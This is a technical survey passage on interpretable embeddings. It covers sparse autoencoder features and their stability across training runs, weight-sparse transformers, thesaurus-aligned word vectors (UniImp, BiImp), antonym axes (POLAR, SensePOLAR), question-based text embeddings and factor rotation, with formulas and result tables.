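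The text can come from any source, because Llama only reads it. The embedding describes the text as Llama represents it. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compare chatbots by the difference in how often each latent appeared in their answers. Grok-4's answers clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than those of nine other leading models. A second language model confirmed this difference by checking the answers directly. Having a language model read all the text to find such differences cost two to eight times as much as using the embeddings.

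Labelled dimensions also let a user discard those that don't matter for the question. Ordinary dense embeddings of 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems grouped them by subject, such as money or distance. Jiang and colleagues kept the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", and got groups that differed in how the solution was written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". These groups were less distinct. A language model given only the group descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right group, compared with 94% and 98% for two of the three dense groups and 42% for the third.

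SAE embeddings had the clearest advantage in searches for a property that a text has but doesn't mention. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding returned a passage about loops, while the SAE embedding returned a passage that repeated itself, because one of the latents responded to repetitive text.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to the training data of Tulu-3, an open chatbot, and found that maths in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for hope in the answers. This led them to the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to add the phrase when a problem had several parts and a named character, to some extent even when the problem was about programming. This is stronger evidence than coherent top words, because interpreting the dimensions led to a correct prediction about a model's behaviour.

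As with the word vectors, nobody chooses the concepts. Search worked best on material that resembled the SAE's training data. About 4,000 of the 65,536 latents had no label, possibly because the company that made the SAE had removed many harmful features, and some of the existing labels were poor enough to need rewriting. Jiang and colleagues add that SAE embeddings are not designed to measure similarity and take more computation to produce than dense ones.

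### From text embeddings to a searchable vocabulary

An SAE can also take as input the embedding vectors that search engines use. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the token vectors of three search models without changing the models. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token, and took less than two hours to train on one processor. The training data was ordinary web text, without queries paired with matching documents.

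They then treated the latents as if they were words and searched with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines normally apply to actual words. Let $w_j(d)$ be the square root of the total activation of latent $j$ over all tokens of document $d$, and $w_j(q)$ the same for the query. The score is

$$\sum_j w_j(q)\,\mathrm{IDF}(j)\,\frac{w_j(d)\,(k_1+1)}{w_j(d) + k_1 K_d}.$$

$\mathrm{IDF}(j)$ is large for latents that occur in few documents. The fraction levels off as $w_j(d)$ grows, which limits how much repetition can raise a document's score, and $K_d$ corrects for the document's length. The constant $k_1$ sets how soon the fraction levels off. BM25 suits natural language because a few words are very common and most are rare, and the latents turned out to have a roughly similar distribution.

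On BEIR, a collection of 15 search tasks, the method raised the average score of Contriever, an older embedding model, from 0.415 to 0.474. Nomic, a stronger model, went from 0.521 to 0.526, which is hardly a difference given that Clavié and colleagues tuned the BM25 settings for each task. The third model, which normally compares queries and documents token by token, fell from 0.547 to 0.500. With a BERT model that had no training for search, the method reached only 0.245, so the useful structure must come from the search training.

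The gain was much larger on LIMIT, a test built to expose the weakness of representing a document by a single vector. Contriever's usual method found 2.7% of the right documents in its first 20 results, while searching with its latents found 51% and BM25 on the words themselves found 95%. Part of this improvement probably comes from using every token's vector instead of one vector per document, which would not require sparse dimensions. Clavié and colleagues note that an earlier method, which applied an SAE to the single document vector, made search substantially worse.

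They also had a language model sort all the latents by type, and agreed with it on all 500 cases they checked. About a third stand for particular words, such as *bridge* in any context. A tenth stand for a narrow idea, such as buying and purchasing. The rest cover broad topics, such as archaeology or software development. So a reader can usually tell from these latents what area a document belongs to, but seldom which precise idea it expresses.

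### Features that change from run to run

If an SAE had found the model's own axes, a second SAE trained on the same vectors should find them again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Features recurred in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most were far from that average, with many recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

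The unstable features, which appeared in some runs but not others, were active on fewer tokens than the stable ones (0.18% against 0.44%) and mostly responded to spelling, punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Together, the unstable features of one run covered much the same region of the space as those of another, but the axes within that region differed from run to run. The choice of axes is arbitrary here, as it is in word2vec, but only in this part of the space, where sparsity doesn't determine them.

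Important features can also be unstable across training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of TopK SAEs by how much removing them worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run. The cause was a single direction that accounts for 97% of the variance in the model's internal vectors, because a few of their values are enormous.

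Suppose the SAE has to rebuild a signal of size 10 along that direction. It can use one feature that points exactly along it, with a value of 10. It can also use two features tilted 60° to either side, with a value of 10 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK allows both solutions, since each stays well within the limit of 64 active features, so different runs end up with different tilted features. An L1 penalty favors the first solution, because the absolute values add up to 10 in the first and 20 in the second.

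When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than 1% change in reconstruction error or in the number of active features. Tilted features still made up 73% of the top 50, but the runs now mostly agreed on them. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the recurring share of the top 50, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Both results cover only the top 50 features; with the direction removed, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred.

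The same direction makes reconstruction look better than it is when measured by the usual score, the share of variance explained. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, but 99.9% of the variance lay along that one direction. The SAEs missed 33% of the remaining variance, so an explanation built from their features leaves that out too.

### Models that are sparse from the start

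Even if different runs agreed, that would not prove that an SAE has found the units the model computes with. Checking this requires a model whose units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built one in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward part to be active at a time. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, so an SAE trained on that output should recover those vectors.

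The SAE recovered the neurons' true vectors only roughly. Korznikov and colleagues gave it the correct number of features and the correct number active, and its reconstruction error was below 4%. But the average cosine between a neuron's true vector and the closest one in the SAE was 0.465. A related network called a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. So an SAE can have low reconstruction error and still find the wrong axes, even when the data really are sparse sums.

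This model's neurons were themselves easy to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so sparsity accounted for most of the improvement. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model to predict text equally well.

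In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections sparse instead. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many others. The models learned to write Python code, and for 20 simple tasks, the part of the network needed for the task was about 16 times smaller than in a dense model of similar ability. In the circuit for closing a quotation, for example, one neuron detects that a quotation has opened, a second has a positive value for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes, and a later layer copies that value to the place where the closing mark belongs.

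Individual weights also became easier to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe the contexts in which each non-zero weight matters, and accepted a description only if it held on new text. They compared two models with the same design, and 9.6% of weights passed in the sparse model, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. In one of Gao's models, 15% passed. Most of the remaining weights are still unexplained.

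Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of equal ability, and do not expect them ever to match the strongest systems. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), it is still difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model trained from scratch is also different from the model people use, so Gao and colleagues trained one alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps that translate between the two models' internal vectors at each layer. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task.

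## Training dimensions to stand for chosen concepts

A sparsity penalty makes some axes better than others, but it doesn't let researchers choose which topics those axes represent. To get one dimension for food and another for warfare, they have to write those concepts into the training objective. Şenel and colleagues did this with their thesaurus-trained version of GloVe, a method later called UniImp, short for unidirectional imparting.

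### One thesaurus group per axis

Roget's Thesaurus arranges English words in a tree that runs from broad classes down to about 1,000 small categories. Şenel and colleagues worked down the tree from the root, keeping each branch with 452 or fewer different words as a group and dividing larger branches into their sub-branches. This gave 566 groups. They dropped the 259 smallest and the 7 with the rarest words, which left 300, one for each dimension.

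Ordinary GloVe learns a word vector $w_i$ and a context vector $c_j$ whose dot product, plus two bias terms, should match the logarithm of $X_{ij}$, the number of times words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. UniImp adds a second cost:

$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\Big[\big(w_i \cdot c_j + b_i + \tilde b_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2 + k\Big(\sum_{l} \mathbf{1}_{i \in F_l}\, g(w_{i,l}) + \sum_{l} \mathbf{1}_{j \in F_l}\, g(c_{j,l})\Big)\Big].$$

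Here $F_l$ is the word group assigned to dimension $l$, $f$ keeps rare word pairs from having too much influence, and $k$ sets the weight of the new cost. The function $g$ falls as the coordinate rises:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2x} & x < 0.5 \\ \dfrac{1}{4e\,x} & x \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The slope of $g$ determines how hard training pushes a word up its axis. The slope's magnitude is 1 at $x = 0$, 0.37 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $x = 2$, so training strongly pushes a food word with a low value on the food axis and barely moves one whose value is already high.

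The groups contain 16,242 different words from a vocabulary of nearly 288,000, and the new loss term acts directly on less than 0.05% of all coordinates. It affects other words indirectly, because GloVe still gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. For example, *guerrilla*, *insurgency* and *mujahideen* ended up near the top of the warfare axis, though none is in the thesaurus group.

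The same mechanism can also place unrelated words on an axis. The top word on the axis for taste is *polish*, with *kraków*, *warsaw* and *katarzyna* further down. Presumably the thesaurus lists *polish* as a form of refinement, while the same lower-case string appears in the training text as the nationality.

With $k = 0.1$, UniImp performed about as well as GloVe. Its accuracy was 80.0% on semantic analogies, compared with 78.9% for GloVe, and 63.5% on grammatical analogies (*run* is to *running* as *walk* is to *walking*), compared with 64.1%. Its correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.58, compared with 0.55. Raising $k$ above 0.3 did not further improve the SEMCAT score, which counts how many words of a human-made category gather at one end of a dimension. That score depends only on the ranking of the words, and the thesaurus words were already at the top by then. Accuracy on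 grammatical analogies fell as $k$ increased.

### A second concept at the negative end

UniImp makes no use of the negative half of each axis. BiImp, which Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues (2022), in *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts*, built on word2vec's skip-gram, assigns a second group to it, so 300 dimensions can hold 600 concepts. For a word $i$ seen near a word $j$, training maximises

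$$\log \sigma(c_j \cdot w_i) + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-c_{z_t} \cdot w_i)\big] - k_w\Big(\sum_{l} \mathbf{1}_{i \in F_l^+}\, g(w_{i,l}) - \sum_{l} \mathbf{1}_{i \in F_l^-}\, g(w_{i,l})\Big),$$

plus the same two sums for the context vector. The $z_t$ are the noise words, and $F_l^+$ and $F_l^-$ are the groups for the two ends of axis $l$.

The printed formula treats the two ends differently. The slope of $g$ gets steeper as $x$ becomes more negative, so training pushes words in a negative group harder the further out they already are. A symmetric formula would have $+g(-w_{i,l})$ in the last sum. If the code follows the printed formula, this asymmetry may explain why BiImp's negative ends scored slightly higher than its positive ends at every weight.

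The two groups on an axis can be opposites, such as male and female, but in the main experiments they were random pairs, redrawn if they had a word in common. Unrelated pairs save space, but if food is at one end of an axis and warfare at the other, a text about army rations could average out near zero, just like a text about neither.

The groups in the comparison below came from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. They damaged the embedding less than groups from Roget's Thesaurus but made it somewhat less readable. OIWE-IPG is the adjusted-step version of Luo and colleagues' non-negative skip-gram, and Parsimax is one of Park and colleagues' rotations. Word2Sense uses a topic model to give each dimension a word sense. POLAR, explained below, uses pairs of antonyms.

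| | Dimensions | SEMCAT score, positive end | SEMCAT score, negative end | Semantic analogies (%) | Grammatical analogies (%) | Word similarity (correlation × 100) | Question classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 300 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 60.7 | 85.8 |
| OIWE-IPG | 300 | 35.5 | – | 32.6 | 25.6 | 48.6 | 79.0 |
| Sparse coding | 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 52.6 | 41.6 | 56.1 | 87.8 |
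| Parsimax | 300 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 60.7 | 85.8 |
| Word2Sense | 2,250 | 34.1 | – | 12.9 | 19.4 | 57.0 | 77.2 |
| POLAR, small | 500 | 23.9 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 84.6 |
| POLAR, large | 1,465 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 82.4 |
| UniImp | 300 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 80.2 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 81.0 |
| BiImp, $k_w$ of 0.1 to 0.2 | 300 | 36.2 to 42.0 | 39.1 to 46.8 | 79.7 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

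The methods didn't all start from the same vectors. UniImp builds on GloVe, which already does worse than word2vec on word similarity, and the large POLAR embedding uses vectors that Google trained on far more text. OIWE-IPG does much worse here than in Luo and colleagues' own tests, where it beat skip-gram on word similarity. SPINE is missing because it performed badly with large vocabularies. When Şenel and colleagues trained it on the full 288,000-word vocabulary for the UniImp comparison, instead of the roughly 15,000 words its inventors had used, its average correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.21, against 0.55 for GloVe.

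BiImp is the only method in the table with a high score at both ends of its axes. At the positive end it scores only slightly higher than OIWE-IPG when $k_w$ is 0.1, but it keeps almost all of word2vec's accuracy on analogies, while OIWE-IPG loses more than half.

BiImp's best readability and its best task results come from different settings. With $k_w = 1$ the SEMCAT scores rise to 52.9 and 57.8, but the task results in the table are averages over weights from 0.025 to 0.2. In a variant with one gender axis and 299 WordNet axes, raising $k_w$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 45.6% on grammatical analogies and from 79.1% to 73.3% on semantic analogies, and lowered the word similarity score from 60.6 to 48.9. Text classification hardly changed. The BiImp paper's claim that the method doesn't sacrifice performance therefore holds only at the lower weights.

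### A test made of word categories

UniImp and BiImp train each axis to collect a human-made category of words, and the SEMCAT score then measures whether each axis has collected one. Şenel and colleagues acknowledge that a dimension should score higher if its thesaurus concept also appears in SEMCAT. They respond that the two word lists come from independent sources, but independent sources can still overlap, because any two people who sort English words by topic will both have a list for food and a list for family.

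The score is also easy to raise without a good embedding. The crude thesaurus averages that tied with UniImp on SEMCAT had only 12% accuracy on semantic analogies.

UniImp still improves on raw GloVe. Judges who saw only words, without the categories, found many more intruders in UniImp than in GloVe.

The ranking against other methods is less certain, because it depends on SEMCAT alone. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, people found the intruder in 94.8% of OIWE-IPG's dimensions, compared with 71% for UniImp in a separate experiment, yet UniImp scores far higher on SEMCAT, 57.5 to 35.5. The two experiments are too different to show which embedding is more readable, but they don't support SEMCAT's ranking either. SEMCAT also puts POLAR at a disadvantage, because the words at the hot end of a cold–hot axis (*sauna*, *chilli*, *July*) belong to no common category.

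The score probably favours methods trained on categories, but these results don't show by how much. A fairer comparison would be to give the same judges an intrusion test on all the embeddings. An easier check would be to remove every SEMCAT category that closely matches one of the training groups and recalculate the scores.

### Antonym axes for finished vectors

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured the connotations of words by asking people to place them on scales between two opposites, such as cold and hot. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, turned such scales into axes for finished word vectors, with no retraining. They subtract the vector of one antonym from that of the other, and the difference is the axis. If the rows of a matrix $A$ hold all these axes, the new vector $p$ for a word with old vector $w$ should satisfy

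$$A^\top p = w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = (A^\top)^{+} w.$$

The vector $p$ lists how much of each axis to add to get $w$ back. The symbol $^{+}$ stands for the pseudo-inverse. If there are fewer axes than original dimensions, the pseudo-inverse gives the closest approximation to $w$. If there are more, many vectors $p$ would work, and it gives the shortest.

A word's value on one scale therefore depends on the other scales in the set, so its cold–hot value doesn't measure only how hot its meaning is. Suppose the cold–hot axis is (1, 0) and a word's vector is (2, 1). With no other axis, the word's cold–hot value is 2. If we add a second axis, (1, 1), the value drops to 1, because $(2, 1) = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 1 \cdot (1, 1)$ and the second axis now accounts for part of the vector.

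The method fails when the number of scales is close to the number of original dimensions, because the equations become nearly degenerate and a tiny change in $w$ can produce a huge change in $p$. Mathew and colleagues therefore left the region around 300 scales out of their plots.

Their main version used 1,468 antonym pairs and 300-dimensional vectors. For word2vec, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 95.8% on question classification and fell from 74.0% to 70.4% on analogies. Most tasks hardly suffered, but this is little evidence about the scales, since even 1,468 random directions would preserve all the information in the vectors. Cosines change because the method stretches the space rather than rotating it. Word similarity results improved on seven of nine test sets for GloVe and got worse on eight of nine for word2vec.

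Mathew and colleagues also tested POLAR's scales with people. For each of 100 words, they mixed the five scales on which the word had the most extreme values with five from the lower half of the word's ranking, and asked three people to pick the five that described the word best. The scale that people chose most often was one of POLAR's five for 88% of the words (chance 50%). Their top two were both among POLAR's five for 67% of the words (chance 22%), and all five matched for 9%. People agreed with each other on only 2.4 scales on average. The leading one or two scales are therefore fairly trustworthy and the rest much less so. For example, the top five for *phone* include mobile–stationary and ear–eye, but also dumb–philosophical.

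POLAR gives each word one vector, so it can't separate the *right* in "right answer" from the *right* in "right side". Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) solved this in *SensePOLAR* by using BERT, whose vectors depend on context. They took 1,763 pairs of opposite word senses from WordNet, ran WordNet's example sentences for each sense through BERT, and averaged the word's vectors. The difference between the averages for two opposite senses became an axis, and the rest of the method follows POLAR. Snow and coal, for example, are far apart on the black–white axis for colour but near neutral on the one for ethnicity.

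To use the new vectors, Engler and colleagues retrained only the last layers of BERT models that others had fine-tuned for a task. On a reading comprehension test, the score stayed at 93.1. The largest losses on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, were on sentence similarity (89.0 to 84.2) and on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another (63.2 to 59.9). In a separate test, people saw a word's ten leading scales, but not its sentence, and chose which of two senses the word had. They were right about 95% of the time, but the researchers had picked the examples by hand.

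Some values seem wrong, such as *doctor* falling far towards *guilty* on the innocent–guilty scale. Engler and colleagues attribute this to news stories being more often about guilty doctors than about innocent ones. The value is an error if the scale is meant to describe doctors, but a finding about BERT if it is meant to describe the model. Each value also depends on 1,762 other scales, so a single odd value isn't strong evidence of either.

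### Why retrofitting doesn't belong here

The 2015 paper by Manaal Faruqui that Simhi and Markovitch list under retraining is not, according to their reference list, the one on sparse coding but another from the same year, on retrofitting. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, adjust finished vectors so that words linked in a dictionary of synonyms or paraphrases move closer together. With $\hat q_i$ for the old vector of word $i$, $q_i$ for the new one and $E$ for the set of links, they minimise

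$$\sum_i \Big[\alpha_i \lVert q_i - \hat q_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \beta_{ij} \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2\Big].$$

The first part keeps each word near its old position, and the second pulls linked words together. In the experiments, $\alpha_i$ is 1 and $\beta_{ij}$ is 1 divided by the number of links word $i$ has. Each word then ends up halfway between its old position and the average new position of the words linked to it. If we link *cat* = (2, 1) and *dog* = (1, 2) from the earlier example, they move to (1.67, 1.33) and (1.33, 1.67), and their cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.98.

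Retrofitting often makes the vectors more useful. With a database of paraphrases, the accuracy of skip-gram vectors on 80 synonym questions from an English exam rose from 85% to 96%. But the formula uses only distances, so rotating the old vectors by 45° before retrofitting just rotates the result by 45°. Retrofitting therefore doesn't give meaning to an axis that had none. UniImp also gets its knowledge from a dictionary, but it assigns each concept to a specific coordinate during training.

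### Answers to yes/no questions

A more recent approach, for whole texts, makes each dimension the answer to a question. In QA-Emb, from *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), a language model writes a list of yes/no questions relevant to a task, then answers every question for every text. The embedding records 1 for yes and 0 for no. In an example from *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), "A study shows that exercise is good for health" becomes (1, 0, 1) if the questions are whether the text is about health, whether it is about politics, and whether it describes research.

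Nobody has to guess what such a dimension stands for, but an embedding with 1,000 dimensions takes 1,000 calls to a language model, which is expensive. Any wrong answer from the model also puts a wrong value in the vector.

CQG-MBQA, a method from 2025, generates its questions from clusters in a large collection of texts. For each cluster, a language model is given some texts from inside it, some from neighbouring clusters and some from further away, and writes ten questions that should get a yes for the texts inside the cluster and a no for the others. The method then discards questions that discriminate poorly or nearly duplicate better ones. The language model answers each remaining question for about 100 texts, and a small regression model learns to predict those answers from an ordinary text embedding. Answering the questions for a new text then takes one ordinary embedding and some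 arithmetic, with no language model calls.

This still left 16,419 questions in Oda and colleagues' replication, too many for anyone to read. So they divided the texts into 40 broad clusters, split each into five, and repeated the split twice more, writing questions at every level.

| Level | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 213 |
| 2 | 200 | 861 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,462 |
| 4 | 4,996 | 13,914 |
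| CQG-MBQA | 5,000 | 16,419 |

Level 4 performed almost the same as CQG-MBQA at clustering, search and rating sentence similarity. Level 3 did only slightly worse with about a fifth as many questions, and Oda and colleagues consider it the best compromise. When the number of questions was limited, broad ones worked better than the same number of specific ones drawn at random.

They also link each specific question to the broader question it comes closest to implying. When explaining why two texts are similar, the system can then replace several questions about kinds of fly with a single question about insects. This shortens the explanation without reducing performance, because the embedding doesn't change.

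Oda and colleagues measure readability as the number of questions a person would have to look at, for instance those answered yes for both of two sentences. This count measures effort but not whether the answers are true. The system performed best when it recorded a yes at any predicted probability above 0.3. Some of the recorded yeses therefore have a probability below 0.5, which makes no the more likely answer, and a person who reads them as facts about the text will sometimes be misled.

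Sources disagree about how good these embeddings are. Oda and colleagues describe the embeddings from CQG-MBQA as comparable to ordinary ones. Early in 2025, Opitz and colleagues had judged that question-based embeddings didn't yet fully match the standard models, probably because it is hard to find questions that work for all kinds of text.

Opitz and colleagues also describe S3BERT, which gives meaning to blocks of dimensions. One block is trained so that two texts have similar values there if they mention the same concepts, another block does this for negation, another for quantities, and so on. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" get an overall similarity of 0.76, which the shared concepts raise and the different numbers lower. Only the similarity within a block can be interpreted, not the individual dimensions, because rotating the block's axes would change the values on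 those dimensions but leave the similarity the same.

### Named concepts inside a network

A concept bottleneck is a layer in the middle of a network, trained to compute a score for each of a list of named concepts. Later layers receive only those scores. In a classifier, a person can then trace a decision to the concepts behind it, check their scores, and correct any that are wrong.

A concept bottleneck makes later layers rely on the named concepts only to the extent that it keeps other information out. Engler and colleagues retrained classifiers on SensePOLAR's scales, a setup that resembles a concept bottleneck, but the 1,763 scales are enough to carry all 768 numbers of a BERT vector, including information unrelated to the antonyms. Bottlenecks are harder to use in language models that generate text, because the next word often depends on details that nobody would list as concepts. The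 designer has to accept worse text or let unnamed information bypass the bottleneck unexplained.

Another option is to fix the positions of only a few concepts and let training arrange the rest. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tries this on colours. A small autoencoder compresses each colour into four numbers. Extra penalties push vivid colours towards the plane of the first two dimensions, make all vectors about the same length, and keep different colours apart. One more penalty draws red to a chosen point, although the training data labels even pure red as red only about half the time.

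The vivid colours formed a colour wheel, with red in the chosen place and the other main colours at regular intervals. Much of this result comes from the extra penalties, which together almost force the vivid colours to spread out around a circle. The anchor keeps the circle from rotating freely. Colours have a simple geometry known in advance, and the network had only a few hundred parameters, so the experiment shows that anchoring works in an easy case. Language concepts such as deception have no such known geometry and are much harder to label.

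### Replacing a model instead of explaining it

Simhi and Markovitch object that retraining leaves the original model unexplained, and their objection applies to BiImp. Its axes show what skip-gram learns when 600 WordNet categories are imposed on it, not what word2vec had stored in its own vectors.

If a readable embedding does the job as well as an opaque one, a company can deploy the readable one instead. It then needs to explain only the readable embedding, because the opaque one no longer makes any decisions. This argument works well for static word vectors, since BiImp at low weights scores within about a point of word2vec on most of the tests and takes little extra training.

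The reply is weaker for today's text embeddings. CQG-MBQA computes its answers from an ordinary embedding, so the opaque model is still part of the system. If that model represents a text badly, thousands of readable answers may be wrong at once, and the answers won't show why.

A replacement also needs checking. The label on a UniImp axis describes what its designers intended it to represent, but training may have added other information, as the Polish cities on the taste axis show. This can happen because GloVe's original loss still uses every coordinate to predict which words occur together, and nothing in the objective keeps unrelated information off the taste axis.

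A different embedding, however readable, does little to answer questions about the original model, such as why a bank's system rejected an applicant last year or whether a widely used embedding associates programmers with men. POLAR and SensePOLAR are more useful here because they re-express the vectors that the original model produced. When Engler and colleagues replaced "American" with "Hispanic" in a sentence, BERT assigned a higher probability to the next sentence being about criminals. The scales on which the two words differed most included documented–undocumented, with "Hispanic" on the undocumented side.

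## Rotating embeddings without labels

A researcher can interpret an existing embedding without replacing it by leaving every vector where it is and choosing new axes. Infinitely many orthogonal transformations do this, and all of them preserve the cosines between vectors, so the researcher needs a rule for picking one. The methods in this section base that rule only on the numbers in the embedding, without a thesaurus or a word list. People then name each axis by looking at the words with the highest and lowest values on it.

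### Factor rotation

Psychologists had the same problem long before word embeddings existed. In exploratory factor analysis, they explain the answers to a questionnaire with a few hidden factors. Each question has a row of numbers, called loadings, that show how strongly the answers to it depend on each factor. Rotating the factors doesn't change how well they fit the answers, and the unrotated factors are often hard to name. Park and colleagues give an example from a survey about engineering.

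| Question | Factor 1 before | Factor 2 before | Factor 1 after | Factor 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared to think up solutions | 0.784 | −0.392 | 0.861 | 0.157 |
| Felt prepared to plan a solution in detail | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.888 | 0.146 |
| Finds many engineering topics interesting | 0.630 | 0.521 | 0.194 | 0.793 |
| Is fascinated by engineering | 0.669 | 0.627 | 0.158 | 0.906 |

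Before the rotation, all four questions depend on the first factor. Afterwards, one factor clearly stands for problem solving and the other for interest. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used the term "simple structure" for this pattern, in which each row and column has a few large values and the rest are small.

Park and colleagues treated words as questions and dimensions as factors. If the rows of $A$ are the word vectors and $T$ is the change of axes, the new vectors are the rows of $\Lambda = AT$. They chose the $T$ that minimises a criterion published by Charles Crawford and George Ferguson in 1970:

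$$f(\Lambda) = (1-\kappa)\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l \ne j} \lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa \sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{l \ne i} \lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2.$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the value of word $i$ on axis $j$, $p$ is the number of words and $m$ is the number of axes. The row term is large when a word has large values on several axes, and the column term is large when an axis has large values for many words. The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Its traditional settings are quartimax (0), varimax ($1/p$), parsimax ($(m-1)/(p+m-2)$) and factor parsimony (1).

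An orthogonal rotation can't change the length of a row, and this simplifies the criterion to

$$f = \text{constant} - \sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}^4 + \kappa \sum_j \Big(\sum_i \lambda_{ij}^2\Big)^2.$$

Minimising $f$ therefore means making the sum of fourth powers large, which favours a few big values over many middling ones. The $\kappa$ term penalises axes that hold more than their share of the squared values. With a vocabulary of 306,491 words, this term can easily outweigh the fourth powers. If all the vectors have length 1, the fourth powers add up to at most 306,491, while the sum multiplied by $\kappa$ is at least 313 million. At $\kappa = 1$, evening out the axes lowers $f$ far more than simplifying them does.

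The useful values of $\kappa$ are therefore tiny, about 0.000003 for varimax and 0.001 for parsimax. (Park and colleagues print 0.0001 for parsimax, which doesn't match their own formula.)

In an oblique rotation, the new axes still have length 1 but can meet at any angle. An oblique rotation in 300 dimensions has 89,700 free parameters, compared with 44,850 for an orthogonal one. The extra freedom is appealing because concepts need not be at right angles to each other. However, cosines computed from the new coordinates no longer match the original ones.

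Park and colleagues found both kinds of rotation with gradient projection, which repeatedly changes $T$ to lower $f$ and then moves it back to the nearest permitted matrix. This search can stop at a matrix that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Gradient Projection Factor Rotation* (Bernaards, 2026), an R package for these rotations, can repeat the search from many random starts. Park and colleagues don't report whether different starts gave them the same axes.

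### Results on word vectors

They trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on the English Wikipedia, keeping the 306,491 words that occurred at least 50 times. They tried all four settings of $\kappa$ with both kinds of rotation and scored the results by the distance ratio, which compares an intruder word's distance from a dimension's top words with the distances among those top words. The task results below are for skip-gram.

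| | Distance ratio, skip-gram | Distance ratio, GloVe | Word similarity (correlation × 100) | Semantic analogies (%) | Grammatical analogies (%) | Question classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | 1.258 | 1.095 | 37.4 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 92.0 |
| Sparse coding, 3,000 dimensions | 1.089 | 1.050 | 39.0 | 64.0 | 59.4 | 91.0 |
| Quartimax, orthogonal | 1.479 | 1.248 | 37.4 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 92.2 |
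| Varimax, orthogonal | 1.477 | 1.289 | 37.4 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 92.2 |
| Parsimax, orthogonal | 1.596 | 1.261 | 37.4 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 92.2 |
| Factor parsimony, orthogonal | 1.300 | 1.102 | 37.4 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 92.2 |
| Varimax, oblique | 1.398 | 1.222 | 42.2 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 93.2 |
| Parsimax, oblique | 1.386 | 1.174 | 42.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 93.2 |

Orthogonal rotation raised the ratio from 1.258 to as much as 1.596 for skip-gram and from 1.095 to as much as 1.289 for GloVe. Word similarity and analogy scores did not change because they depend only on cosines, which rotation preserves. Factor parsimony barely helped, which fits the arithmetic above.

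On one randomly chosen dimension of the raw skip-gram vectors, the top five words were *money*, *toured*, *season*, *announced* and *banned*. On one dimension of the parsimax version, they were *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*.

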